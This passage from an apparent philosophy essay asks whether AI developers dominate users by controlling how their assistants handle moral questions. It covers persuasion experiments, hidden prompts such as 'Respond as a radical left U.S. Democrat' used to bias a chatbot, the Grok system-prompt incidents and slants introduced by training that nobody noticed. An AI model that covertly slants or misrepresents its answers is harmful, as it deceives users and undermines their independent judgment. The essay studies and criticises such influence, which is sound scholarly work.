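Announcing a nudge isn't enough to prevent an invasion, because people can know that a company is manipulating them and still be unable to do anything about it. Capasso separates what manipulation is from what makes it wrong, so a hidden nudge might be acceptable if it is under democratic control, and a fully disclosed one might not be. She also limits the complaint to choices that matter in social life, which excludes most ordinary upbringing and persuasion. She contrasts this with approaches inspired by Michel Foucault, on which any rearrangement of power might amount to domination.

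Capasso's first two tests work poorly for influence on values because they rely on the woman's interests and values, which the assistant may have changed. Once it has won her over, its nudges serve her interests as she now sees them. Judging by her old values would make every change of mind suspect. The tests about control avoid this problem, so they are better here. But Capasso also says that an invasion completely displaces a person's will and makes the manipulator the author of the decision. Slanted answers rarely do that, so Capasso would have to relax this condition for her account to cover most assistants.

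Accounting for the influence of tone requires a bigger change to the theory. Hoeksema (2025), in *A Republican Perspective on Digital Domination*, argues that the standard account focuses on powerful agents who interfere in particular choices, and so leaves out how digital platforms shape norms and values through habit and routine. He draws on "radical" republicans, who think that social and economic structures, and not only individual masters, can dominate people. One of them, Michael Thompson, distinguishes two dimensions of domination. In *extractive* domination, one party takes a surplus from another, as capitalists take from workers in his example. *Constitutive* domination is control over the norms and values that lead people to accept such relations as legitimate. Hoeksema applies the idea of constitutive domination to platforms. Users click through consent notices so often that agreeing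 becomes automatic, and they come to take for granted a digital world that a few firms designed.

He presents this as a supplement to Pettit's account, and it covers the assistant that makes assisted dying sound routine. There is also historical support for taking norms seriously. Farrell cites Alan Coffee's work on the United States after Emancipation, where norms of racial hierarchy continued to shape how free people could be.

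Thompson excludes ordinary upbringing from constitutive domination by requiring that a select group at the top of a hierarchy shape the norms *in its own interest*. This condition gives odd results for AI assistants. If an assistant made it seem normal to consult an AI before any serious decision, its developer would profit and so meet the condition. But if it made assisted dying seem normal because the developer's staff sincerely believed in it, the developer might gain nothing and so not count as dominating anyone. Republicans can hardly accept that, since they hold that a master dominates his slaves even when he is kind. Without the condition, however, every family and village school may count as dominating children. Republicans could instead ask whether anyone can hold the group to account, but then a popular novelist who changes how readers think about dying would also seem to dominate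 them, since novelists answer to nobody for such influence.

Hamilton applies the idea of domination directly to thought. He separates algorithms' power over behaviour from what he calls their "ideational" power to shape how people see the world. His example of power over behaviour is a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because he fears that targeted advertisements will give away the surprise. For ideational power, he cites a Facebook experiment in which researchers made people's news feeds more positive or more negative, and the users then shared more of the same emotion. Hamilton's approach lets a critic object to a developer's power over the woman's beliefs even if she never has to make a decision about a dying parent.

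Hamilton quotes Pettit's formula, which concerns a capacity to interfere in certain *choices*. But he reaches his conclusion by applying it to users' emotions and political beliefs, without explaining how anyone interferes in a belief. Pettit's idea of responding to reasons could explain this, since a developer could interfere in a belief by misrepresenting the reasons for and against it.

Hamilton also admits that recent research dispels some of the fears about social media, but says that the algorithms' potential to influence people still compromises their freedom. His argument depends more on evidence about the algorithms' effects than he suggests, because if they could not change what people think, they would not give anyone even an unused power to influence people.

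He readily accepts that his argument also applies to television and newspapers. This is consistent, but the argument also seems to apply to anyone whom others listen to, because any such person has some power over what they think. If misrepresentation remains the test, fewer cases count as interference. A teacher who shapes a pupil's conscience by example and argument interferes only if she hides the other side of the question. Most influence through tone then falls outside the theory, which is a real weakness if habit and routine change people's values as much as Hoeksema thinks.

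The argument against developers requires only that some ways of shaping moral views count as interference, and slanted summaries, deliberate omissions and false assessments are enough. Domination also depends on what a developer is able to do. A developer that can set its assistant's tone can usually slant its summaries too, so a critic who worries about tone can object to the power to slant summaries without claiming that tone itself interferes with anyone.

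### Values that nobody meant to instil

A developer often won't know what its assistant is doing. Anthropic reports that training in one narrow behaviour can have broad effects. Suppose a company trains an assistant to be brisk and practical, and nobody at the company notices that this also makes it play down religious objections whenever it summarises a moral debate. The woman's summary is as one-sided as if the company had intended it, but on Pettit's account the company hasn't interfered with her, because he counts only what an agent does knowingly as interference. He notes that others, such as the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, disagree.

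The verdict changes once someone at the company tests the assistant and finds the slant. The company can no longer call the slant an accident, and if it leaves the slant in place, it knowingly gives a misleading summary to each new user who asks for one. Because retraining is slow, the company should have reasonable time to correct the problem.

*Flood the Zone with Shit* (2025), a paper on algorithms as a source of domination, describes a similar situation at Facebook, whose news feed gave reactions such as "love" and "angry" up to five times the weight of a "like". An internal study found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Any manager who read the study and kept those weights was accepting that effect, whatever the engineers had intended. However, knowing about an effect isn't enough to make it interference. A developer that discovers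 that its assistant's manner makes a view seem normal hasn't misrepresented anything merely by discovering this.

The woman will see the knowledge condition as a flaw, because the summary skews her view of her father's request to the same degree whether or not anyone at the company knows. Republicans can answer that domination is subjection to another's *will*. Hoeksema discusses Lovett's example of an island where a few masters hold many slaves until the masters repent and leave. The former slaves may still be malnourished, but Lovett says that nobody dominates them any longer. Like their hunger, the unnoticed slant does real harm without subjecting anyone to another's will. Radical republicans would reply that a structure can dominate too, but the standard theory doesn't have to cover every harm, and people can still condemn a careless company for its carelessness.

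The condition also protects developers less than it appears to, because Pettit requires a dominator to know about its *power*, not about every effect of that power. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents about how they want their assistants to handle moral questions, so they can hardly deny knowing that they could slant a summary. A developer that doesn't know about a particular slant may not be interfering with the woman, but it can still dominate her if nothing checks its power to slant answers on purpose.

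Capasso suggests a way to deal with companies that avoid testing so as not to know what it would reveal. She distinguishes innocent and negligent misrepresentation from the fraudulent kind, which in common law involves recklessness about whether a statement is true, and she allows that "culpable carelessness" can lie behind uncontrolled misrepresentation. A developer that knows training can shift an assistant's outlook in unforeseen ways, but doesn't look for such shifts, is reckless in roughly this sense. Pettit's theory could accommodate this fairly easily, since his early definition requires only that interference be "more or less" intentional. A developer that tested seriously but missed the slant would still not count as interfering.

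## How much power developers have over users' views, and what checks it

Slanted answers give a developer power over its users only if those answers influence users' moral views. Several large experiments show that assistants can change people's views, though the change is far from certain in any one person and much of it wears off.

### Models under orders to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments. Nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers told the model which position to argue for. Across all the set-ups, the conversation moved people an average of 9.4 points towards that position on a 100-point scale, compared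 with people who had no such conversation.

The large gains in persuasiveness came from later training and standing instructions, two of the points at which developers already set an assistant's moral outlook. The researchers estimate that a model built with ten times the computing power would gain about 1.6 points, yet two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, apparently the same size but with different later training, were 3.5 points apart. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence were 27 per cent more persuasive than models simply told to be as persuasive as possible, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point.

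People other than developers can do this too. The researchers wrote the instructions themselves. They also made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o by having a second model pick the most promising of a dozen draft replies. But a campaign group that copied them would still have to find an audience, whereas the woman came to OpenAI on her own.

The more persuasive GPT-4o was also less accurate, with a share of accurate claims about 12.5 percentage points lower. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, though. When the researchers told another model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. The number of checkable claims predicted persuasiveness. This is partly reassuring on Pettit's definition, because a developer could change minds by open argument, which isn't interference. But it could also do so by misrepresentation,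 and its users would be unlikely to notice. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that it had lied or made things up.

That paper reports four further experiments, with almost 7,000 people, on whether AI is more persuasive than skilled humans. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they still lost. The debaters matched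 the AI only when the researchers limited it to human length and speed. Without those limits, it replied with nearly 300 words in under a second and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when restricted. Capasso counts overwhelming people with information as a form of manipulation, and 37 claims in a quarter of an hour must come close to that. Participants, however, felt they had learned more from the unrestricted AI.

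These effects fade. A month after one of the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their later participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect. This is a serious gap, since many people talk to an assistant every day.

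People may act on an influence before it fades, and the consequences can last. In one of the 2026 experiments, participants talked to an AI or a professional fundraiser and could then give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation, but the charity still had the money from the first. If a slanted answer tips the woman towards helping her father to die and she acts within the week, she cannot undo that even if the effect wears off by the following year.

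Lovett and Pettit would want to know how likely a developer is to succeed if it tries. Of the participants who began by opposing the AI's position, 48 per cent ended up supporting it, compared with between 24 and 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders. A developer that tried to convert a particular user would therefore fail about as often as it succeeded, which makes it a weak master by historical standards. But to interfere with the user, it only has to leave her with a false picture of one of her options, whatever she then decides. People's poor record at spotting false claims suggests that this would be much easier.

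These participants were all paid volunteers discussing public policy, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sit through such dense conversations outside a survey. Someone with a dying father presumably would, but she may also have firmer views than a volunteer who has just learned which policy they will discuss.

### Influence without an argument

A developer that wanted to shift users' moral opinions would probably do so without having its assistant argue for anything. GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection* describes an experiment closer to what users would have to fear. A team including a researcher named Fisher recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to use ChatGPT. According to PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI*, the team created biased versions by adding a hidden line to everything a participant typed,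 such as "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat." The team didn't tell participants that their assistant might be biased. Participants used the assistant to learn about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve), and in a second task they divided up a budget.

Participants shifted towards the assistant's bias on both tasks, even when it went against their own party. According to the summary in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), recognising the bias gave them little protection. This is almost exactly the case of a one-sided summary that passes for a full one, because people asked for information and somebody they couldn't see had used a single sentence to turn the answer into advocacy. The team chose obscure subjects on which few people would already have opinions, so the result may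 not apply to the death penalty or abortion. It may well apply to the finer questions the woman will meet, such as whether it is wrong to give a dying man sedatives that could shorten his life.

Writing tools can influence views on better-known questions. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reported an early experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which people who wrote about social media with a biased assistant were twice as likely to produce a paragraph agreeing with it. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two later experiments on 2,582 people. Participants wrote about a contested issue while a tool suggested ways to finish their sentences that favoured one side, and afterwards their stated attitudes had moved towards that side. The issues included whether to abolish the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according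 to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at roughly half a point on a five-point scale, and adds that most people noticed neither the bias nor the change in their own views.

One explanation, from *Reactive Writers* (2026), is that people who write with suggestions on the screen stop searching their memories for something to say and instead judge and elaborate on what the tool suggests. The woman whose software suggests "robbed of his dignity" may reject the phrase and still end up writing about dignity.

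Warnings about bias do seem to help in open conversation. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes 2,144 people who each discussed an economic misconception they held with ChatGPT, which was less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased. But Particle.news reports that warnings made no meaningful difference with the writing tool. Perhaps people guard against a speaker who is trying to convince them but don't think of a half-finished sentence as coming from a speaker. In any case, a reputation for bias protects users only if it is accurate, and politicians have their own reasons for calling an assistant partisan.

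None of these experiments shows whether people weighed the reasons they heard, which matters a good deal to Pettit. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) studied this in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, using everyday dilemmas between helping oneself and helping others. Participants trusted human advisers more than AI, but the same advice changed their answers equally whether they thought it came from a philosopher or a machine. They followed an assistant that had just given irrelevant advice as readily as one that had given sensible advice. Good reasons persuaded them no more than a bare recommendation, although plainly absurd reasons may have put them off. They seem to have checked that the advice wasn't ridiculous before following it.

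If an assistant has a slant, it is worrying that its users won't test its arguments very hard. But this supports the case against developers less directly than it first appears to. Even if users give advice like "You should tell him the truth" more weight than it deserves, the advice doesn't misrepresent anything, so it isn't interference.

Ordinary answers have some effect as well. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which people read the summaries that popular chatbots produce in reply to simple questions about historical events. The summaries shifted readers' social and political opinions, even though nobody had asked the chatbots to persuade. Dolan's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (2026) adds that the shift was subtle and happened even when the information was accurate.

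How much this evidence matters depends on one's theory of freedom. Carter and Kramer, who care about how likely interference is, should look mainly at ordinary use, where the effects appear to be small and need not be intended. For Pettit, the experiments with hidden instructions and tilted suggestions matter more, because they make it hard to deny that developers have the capacity to influence users' views. Developers can hardly claim not to know they have it, since Hackenburg and colleagues published experiments on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

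### Grok in May and July 2025

Researchers wrote the hidden instructions in those experiments. But the instructions for Grok, the assistant that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network X, changed in a live product that millions of people could see.

On 14 May 2025 Grok began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. Kreuder (2025), in *Grok, Is This True?*, mentions replies to posts about baseball. When users asked why, Grok answered that its creators had instructed it to accept the claim as true. The next day xAI said that someone, whom it didn't name, had broken company policy by changing the bot's system prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor the bot's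 answers around the clock.

In June Musk complained about Grok and promised an upgrade. Early in July xAI added lines to Grok's published prompt telling it to regard the media as biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and blamed hatred of white people on Ashkenazi Jews. xAI deleted the posts. Musk said that Grok had been "too eager to please" and that users had manipulated it. Kreuder finds this explanation hard to reconcile with the instructions xAI had just added.

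A few days later xAI apologised and gave a fuller account, which partly reconciles the two. It blamed an update to the software that passed instructions to Grok, not the underlying model. For about 16 hours, old instructions had told Grok not to worry about offending the politically correct and to match the tone of whatever post it was answering, which led it to match the tone of extremists.

A few sentences were enough to change the assistant's outlook, and only people inside the company could write them. If xAI's account of the May incident is right, even its managers had not approved the change. From a republican standpoint that is worse, because it means users are subject to the power of any employee able to make such a change, as well as that of the managers.

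Kreuder reaches the republican conclusion through the example of a student whose rich, vindictive uncle offers to pay for medical school. The student can do more than before, but only while she stays on his good side. Kreuder thinks that people who rely on chatbots to check facts are in a similar position. They depend on the preferences of whoever owns the program, even if the owner never misleads anyone. He adds that reliance leads to more reliance, because people who let a chatbot do their thinking get worse at thinking for themselves.

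The comparison is imperfect in two ways. The uncle has power because the student has no other way to pay, whereas a Grok user can look things up elsewhere, at least while they keep the habit of doing so. The uncle also controls the student by threatening to withdraw his money, while xAI's power over users lies in misrepresentation rather than threats. Grok's posts of May and July were very ineffective as misrepresentation. People noticed within hours, and nobody has shown that the posts led any reader to admire Hitler or change their mind about South Africa.

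Still, a little text changed what Grok told everyone, and Fisher's experiment showed that a little text can change what people think when they don't notice it. People noticed the change to Grok because it was so crude. If someone at xAI had instead added a line telling Grok to describe religious objections to assisted dying briefly and without enthusiasm, users asking about baseball would not have seen anything odd.

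In the same month, reporters found that a new version of Grok looked up Musk's opinions before it answered controversial questions. Nobody seems to have planned this. xAI explained that when someone asked the model what it thought, it reasoned that it was an xAI product and searched for what the company or Musk had said. Like any unnoticed slant, this would have become interference only if xAI had learned that users were getting its owner's opinions as the assistant's own assessment and had chosen to keep it that way.

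### What could stop a developer

For republicans, a check on power has to work even when the powerful party doesn't want it to. Developers currently face several restraints, some of which meet this standard better than others.

Law is the check that developers control least, since no company can repeal a statute. The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, which is very close to Pettit's idea of misrepresentation. But the ban applies only where the distortion causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It would be hard to apply to a summary that leaves a user with a lopsided view of the arguments about assisted dying. In the United States, the constitutional protection of speech makes it hard for the government to dictate what opinions a company's product may express. There is a republican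 reason to welcome this, because a government that could set the moral outlook of every assistant would be a much more dangerous master than OpenAI. In *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, Maas (2025) thinks that regulation of AI is generally ineffective, and blames an "innovation-friendly" approach that existing social and economic structures make possible.

Courts also bind developers, but only when someone brings a case, and users who receive a slanted summary usually don't know that it was slanted. In July 2025, Reuters reported, a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content after the authorities said that it had insulted President Erdoğan. xAI couldn't ignore the order, but the case is a poor model for protecting freedom of thought. The order served people who already had a great deal of power over what Turks may read, rather than users whom Grok had misled.

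Investors can constrain a company's managers by replacing them, but to users, investors are part of the company. They may object to a slant that loses customers and welcome one that pleases a government or an advertiser. At xAI, investors were hardly a separate check, because Musk owned the company and his preferences were the ones people worried about.

Staff are closer to a check than investors are, because a developer can't train a model without them and they can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. Their resistance works best when each knows the others will back them up, as with Lovett and Pettit's citizens. A company can prevent that confidence from forming by quickly sacking the first objector. Users also didn't choose the staff, who have moral views of their own. The change to Grok in May apparently came from inside the company, and an employee who is ready to rewrite a prompt for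 a cause adds to the power that needs checking.

Press and public opinion were the most effective check in the Grok case. xAI removed the offending instructions because many people were appalled. Pettit's concession that social norms can sometimes be a sufficient check helps developers most here, because an AI company depends on its reputation in a way that a slave-owner never did. Public opinion may be quite a strong restraint on anything as blatant as praising Hitler, although it didn't prevent a second scandal less than two months after the first.

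Public disapproval is a far weaker check on a subtle slant. People can disapprove only of what they notice, and most people who used the biased writing tools didn't notice the bias. Researchers can find what ordinary users miss, as the Yale study did, but they have to test the right subject before the developer changes the model again. People also disapprove of different things. An assistant that leaned towards supporting assisted dying would lower some people's opinion of its developer and raise other people's. A norm can restrain a company from doing what people agree is wrong, but there is no such agreement on moral questions that divide reasonable people.

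The remaining check is developers' own promises, which they can also withdraw. Anthropic used to pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities in its models, that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the new version dropped the pledge and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

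The policy covered catastrophic risks, not how Claude discusses a user's dying father. Anthropic also changed it publicly, and one can argue that a lone company achieves little by pausing while its rivals carry on. A republican can accept all of that and still object that Anthropic decided for itself whether its reasons were good enough, like the friend with the key to the alcohol cupboard who concludes, perhaps sensibly, that circumstances have changed. If a company will reconsider a promise about catastrophic risks when competition gets fierce, it is hard to see why OpenAI's promise to keep system messages from compromising objectivity should be any firmer.

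Developers' power to interfere in people's moral thinking is therefore partly checked. A developer that had its assistant tell outrageous lies would face legal trouble, bad press and probably opposition from its own employees. But little besides its own good intentions would stop it from slightly biasing summaries on questions that already divide the public. The woman could ask another company's assistant, but she would first need some reason to suspect the first one.

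### Whose power it is

Many people shape an AI assistant, and together they can have power over its users even if no single programmer has much. Maas (2022) argues this in *Machine learning and power relations*, using the example of software that decides who gets a loan. Managers commission the software, programmers write it, a bank uses it, and an applicant depends on all of them to get the loan. Drawing on the psychologist Cristiano Castelfranchi, Maas argues that if you need someone else to do something before you can reach your goal, that person has power over you. She calls the group's power over the applicant domination because the applicant has no effective way to hold them to account.

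This settles the worry about the number of people involved, since a company organises them into a single agent. But it fits a moral adviser less well than a bank. The applicant can't approve her own loan, whereas the woman can think about her father without OpenAI's help, as people long did before AI. Her dependence comes from habit and convenience, and it grows as she stops asking anyone else.

Maas's doctoral thesis, *Freedom in the Digital Age* (2025), traces the domination of people affected by AI to the distribution of decision-making power, technical limitations, and social structures that strengthen developers and weaken everyone else. The technical limitations make developers' power harder to check because, Maas argues, nobody can be held to account for a system that nobody fully understands. But they also make that power harder to use. A developer that doesn't understand its own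 model is less able to steer users at will, and for Pettit domination consists of that ability. The social structures better explain why the checks are so weak. If governments want AI companies to flourish and no organisation represents users, even a well-meaning developer will have more unchecked power than it wanted.

All this assumes that the assistant does what its developer wants. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) considers an AI too intelligent for people to control. Many researchers hope to make such a system friendly, so that it would always look after human interests. Sparrow thinks this would make us well-treated pets. Republican freedom requires power to be "hostage to reason", which means that those who hold it must listen to people and can be stopped if they don't. A friendly superintelligence might listen, but nobody could stop it if it ceased to. Sparrow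 doubts that its designers could make it incapable of ever wanting to harm us, and doubts that it would still count as an agent if they did.

Sparrow's conclusion follows quite directly from Pettit's premises, and he uses it to argue that research which might lead to superintelligence should stop. It has less bearing on an assistant that its developer can still retrain or withdraw, because the developer can take back whatever power the assistant has over the woman's thinking. But Sparrow's argument still shows why a developer can't answer republicans by giving its assistant excellent values. The developer can replace those values as long as it remains in control, and if it doesn't remain in control, the assistant becomes the user's master instead.

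Sparks and Jayaram (2022) use the same theory in *Rule by Automation* to argue that handing government decisions to machines could make people freer. A police officer who may search anyone he reasonably suspects has a good deal of discretion, and people on the street are at the mercy of how he uses it. A machine that applied a fixed rule would have no moods or favourites, so nobody would have to be polite to it. Since the machine has no will of its own, they argue, it can't dominate anyone, and replacing the officer with it removes one source of domination.

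Something similar is true of assistants. The woman might otherwise have asked a priest, a doctor or a sister who stands to inherit, and any of them could slant the answer to suit themselves. ChatGPT has no stake in her father's house. If it applied the same rule to everybody who asked her question, she would at least escape the whims of the people around her.

A machine with no will of its own can still carry out somebody else's, as Sparks and Jayaram recognise. Their example is a bank that automates its lending. If customers can't challenge the decisions, had no say in choosing the officials who adopted the system, and couldn't all accept the reasons behind it, the software just carries out the bankers' will. They think automation reduces domination when the people's representatives or their delegates adopt the system, citizens can contest its decisions, and it gives weight only to considerations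 that all citizens can accept. Pettit sets similar conditions for officials who use their own judgment, and says that an unfavourable decision made under those conditions is just "tough luck".

Today's assistants are much more like the bank's software than that public system, because users don't choose the people who write OpenAI's specification or xAI's prompts. Sparks and Jayaram allow that even rules imposed from above are better than case-by-case whim. They quote Lovett's explanation that people who know the rules can plan their lives around them and needn't curry favour. That benefit depends on the rules staying the same long enough for people to learn them, but Grok's rules changed twice in eight weeks, once apparently without xAI's permission.

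## Whether domination explains the worry better than coercion, partiality or manipulation

The argument against developers relies on the premise that an unchecked power to interfere with a basic liberty is objectionable even if it is never used. If so, two assistants could give the same answer and only one would be objectionable, because only its owner had the unchecked power to make it answer differently. One way to test the premise is to vary an assistant's answers and its owner's power separately.

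An assistant may be even-handed or partisan. When asked about assisted dying, an even-handed assistant sets out the law, the arguments and the disagreements fairly, while a partisan one says it supports assisted dying and argues for it. The company that owns the assistant may also be checked or unchecked. An unchecked company could have the assistant mislead people tomorrow, and nobody could stop it. A checked company has to answer to outsiders whom it can't overrule or replace, and who can read the assistant's instructions and make the company correct misleading answers. Probably no developer today faces checks that thorough, but a clear contrast makes the test easier.

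According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), typical manipulative tactics include exaggerating one option's advantages and making someone feel guilty for preferring another. In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar say we manipulate people when, to change what they do, we undermine their ability to make choices that further their own goals, for instance by preying on their emotions. They don't require secrecy, because many of our weaknesses affect us even when we know about them. So an assistant that openly supports assisted dying could still manipulate the woman with the dying father by telling her what a loving daughter would do.

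These are the complaints a user could fairly make about each assistant:

| Assistant | Coercion | Partiality | Manipulation | Domination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed, checked owner | No | No | No | No |
| Even-handed, unchecked owner | No | No | No | Yes |
| Partisan, checked owner | No | Yes | Only if it uses manipulative tactics | No |
| Partisan, unchecked owner | No | Yes | Only if it uses manipulative tactics | Yes |

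Coercion never applies, because the woman can ignore all four assistants. Technology companies usually come closest to coercing users when they close their accounts. *Non-domination as a barely fulfillable aspiration under surveillance capitalism* (Helder, 2026) describes a man whom Google locked out of his account for breaking its terms of service, without explaining exactly what he had done. A developer that threatened to do this to users who rejected its assistant's moral views would be coercing them, but people can be uneasy about assistants without suspecting such a threat.

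Partiality depends only on the answers and domination only on the owner, so they disagree about two of the assistants.

### A fair answer from an unchecked owner

Suppose two even-handed assistants give a woman the same answer, word for word, but only one has an owner who has to keep it honest. A republican will trust that assistant and not the other, while someone who objects only to what assistants say must treat them alike.

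Carter and Kramer would reply that the two cases differ only in risk, and that if the unchecked owner is decent enough, they may not differ. But to judge the risk with a checked owner, the woman needs to know only that the checks work, while with an unchecked one she has to keep finding out who runs the company, who might buy it and which governments it wants to please. Having to do this is a burden even if every answer the AI gives her is fair.

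It is only a burden if she thinks about the company, though. Pettit thinks that a user who never does is just as unfree as one who worries about it constantly. If she never thinks about the company and it never misleads her, it is hard to identify anything that has gone worse in her life. The premise then rests on the intuition about the kindly master.

The premise has better support when we consider what to ask of developers. Benn and Lazar discuss proposals to make social media platforms promote accurate information. They think this would ease one problem by worsening another, because it would give still more power to a few unaccountable companies. A campaign for fairer assistants has the same drawback, because if it succeeds, OpenAI will decide more often, and with more public approval, what counts as a fair account of assisted dying. A critic who cares only about partiality can't object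 to this, but most people would probably want to know who would make those decisions before they welcomed the change.

### An openly partisan assistant

Suppose a humanist association runs an assistant that openly supports assisted dying, and outside inspectors make sure that it gets the law right and describes opposing arguments accurately. A Catholic who uses it will meet determined opposition, but on Pettit's account he isn't dominated, because the association can't deceive him about his options and he can argue back or stop reading.

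Whether the inspectors protect the Catholic depends on whom they answer to. If only the association's members could appoint them, he would still be at the mercy of people who reject his religion. Extending the vote to everyone might not be enough either. The writer Jamie Susskind proposes that algorithms should meet a community's moral standards, as determined democratically. Hamilton objects that even democratically chosen standards may violate some members' freedom. A majority could easily approve of misleading summaries of an unpopular faith. So the Catholic needs protection that doesn't depend on the majority agreeing with him.

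Suppose that he has it. He may still feel that the assistant is unfair, and whether he is right seems to depend on what other assistants are available. If the association's assistant is one of many, it resembles a campaigning magazine. If every phone in the country comes with it, his side of the argument will always have the weaker advocate, however accurately the assistant describes it. His complaint is then about getting a fair hearing, and domination doesn't explain it, because nobody has the power to misrepresent anything to him.

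### What a checked developer can still get wrong

Even if inspectors thoroughly check the company that owns an assistant, the assistant may mistakenly tell the woman that helping her father would be legal. The inspectors notice the error and have it corrected within a week, but by then she has acted on the advice and faces prosecution. Nobody dominated her. The company didn't even interfere with her in Pettit's sense, because it didn't know the answer was wrong. She can complain of carelessness, or simply of a false answer on a matter where accuracy was vital.

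An answer can be harmful without being false. An assistant could tell a sick man that he is a burden to his family and should consider their interests. That might be true, and the assistant might present it openly as one opinion among several. Inspectors who looked only for misrepresentation would find nothing wrong with it. To object, they would need a standard of care for people in distress, which the theory of domination doesn't provide.

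### When every assistant has similar values

Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their competitors all produce assistants that treat assisted dying mainly as a matter of patient choice. Nobody planned this, but the companies trained their models on much the same text and hired similar people to rate the answers. A user who tries several assistants gets the same view from each, and may reasonably conclude that it is what informed people think.

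Pettit's account of group agents rules out the claim that the industry as a whole dominates the user. In his examples of a council and a team of lifesavers, all the members know that they share a goal, and each does their part because they expect the others to do theirs. Competing developers have ended up with similar products, but they have no shared goal of promoting a view about assisted dying, and none of them relies on the others to promote it.

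Even groups that coordinate can act together only in the ways their plans allow. Pettit's example is drivers, who avoid collisions by all following the rules of the road but have no plan that would let them attack cyclists together. Similarly, a joint standard for reporting security flaws wouldn't give developers collective power over anyone's moral views, but a joint standard for answering moral questions might. If developers agreed on what their assistants should say about assisted dying, and each kept to the agreement because the others did, they would start to look like a team that could dominate users.

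Without such an agreement, each developer may still dominate its own users, but nobody is responsible for the similarity. Dorothea Gädeke, another republican philosopher, has a broader account of domination that might cover this case. She argues that a woman who avoids depending on any particular man can still suffer "systemic" domination by sexist norms, which many people keep going without any of them being her master. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, replies that it is hard to make sense of domination without a person, group or thing that dominates. He thinks Gädeke has described a real wrong, but that the wrong is social hierarchy rather than domination.

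Kolodny imagines a place without taxis where drivers sometimes pick up hitchhikers. Because of prejudice, many drivers stop for white people and none stop for black people. Driving past does not interfere with a hitchhiker's choices, yet white people clearly have an advantage. Kolodny also describes a case that involves no difference in power. The law announces harsher and more condemnatory punishments for assaults on white people than for assaults on black people. Both sets of punishments deter equally well, but the law still shows black people less regard.

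If assistants with similar values all presented secular reasons as arguments and religious reasons as things that some people happen to believe, religious users would get less regard than everyone else. They could object without identifying a dominator or proving that anyone misled them. So Kolodny's theory explains what is wrong with unplanned similarity among assistants better than Pettit's does, at least when the similarity puts some people below others. When it only makes everyone's opinions more alike, neither theory does much to explain what might be wrong with it.

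### Newspapers, teachers and clergy

People have always influenced one another's moral views. Newspaper owners choose what their readers hear about, teachers shape children for years, and priests claim to speak for God. If developers dominate their users, these people also seem to dominate those they influence, and a complaint that applies to almost everyone with an audience may prove too much.

Hamilton accepts this consequence for the press and adds only that AI may be a greater threat because it is more sophisticated. He doesn't explain why a free country should tolerate newspapers. Republicans who don't want to condemn all newspapers need to show how a newspaper's power differs from an AI developer's.

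Republican theorists can start by setting aside influence that works through reasons. Pettit distinguishes between congenial and uncongenial control, and *Flood the Zone with Shit* applies this distinction to news feeds. Congenial control works through reasoning that people share in a spirit of mutual respect, and it leaves them in charge of their options. A priest who preaches against assisted dying has this kind of influence over his congregation. He would have uncongenial control if he could have people shunned for disagreeing, or if he lied to them about what the law allowed. Where churches could ruin dissenters, people complained about that power, and it would be odd if it were acceptable under a theory of freedom.

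Much of the remaining difference comes from checks on power. A teacher has great power over what a class believes, but colleagues, parents and inspectors can find out what she teaches and have it changed. A newspaper owner faces fewer checks, but he has to print his slant where rivals can read it, and they sell papers by pointing it out. An assistant answers each person in private and can word each answer differently. Unless the woman shows other people its answer, they can't tell her what it left out.

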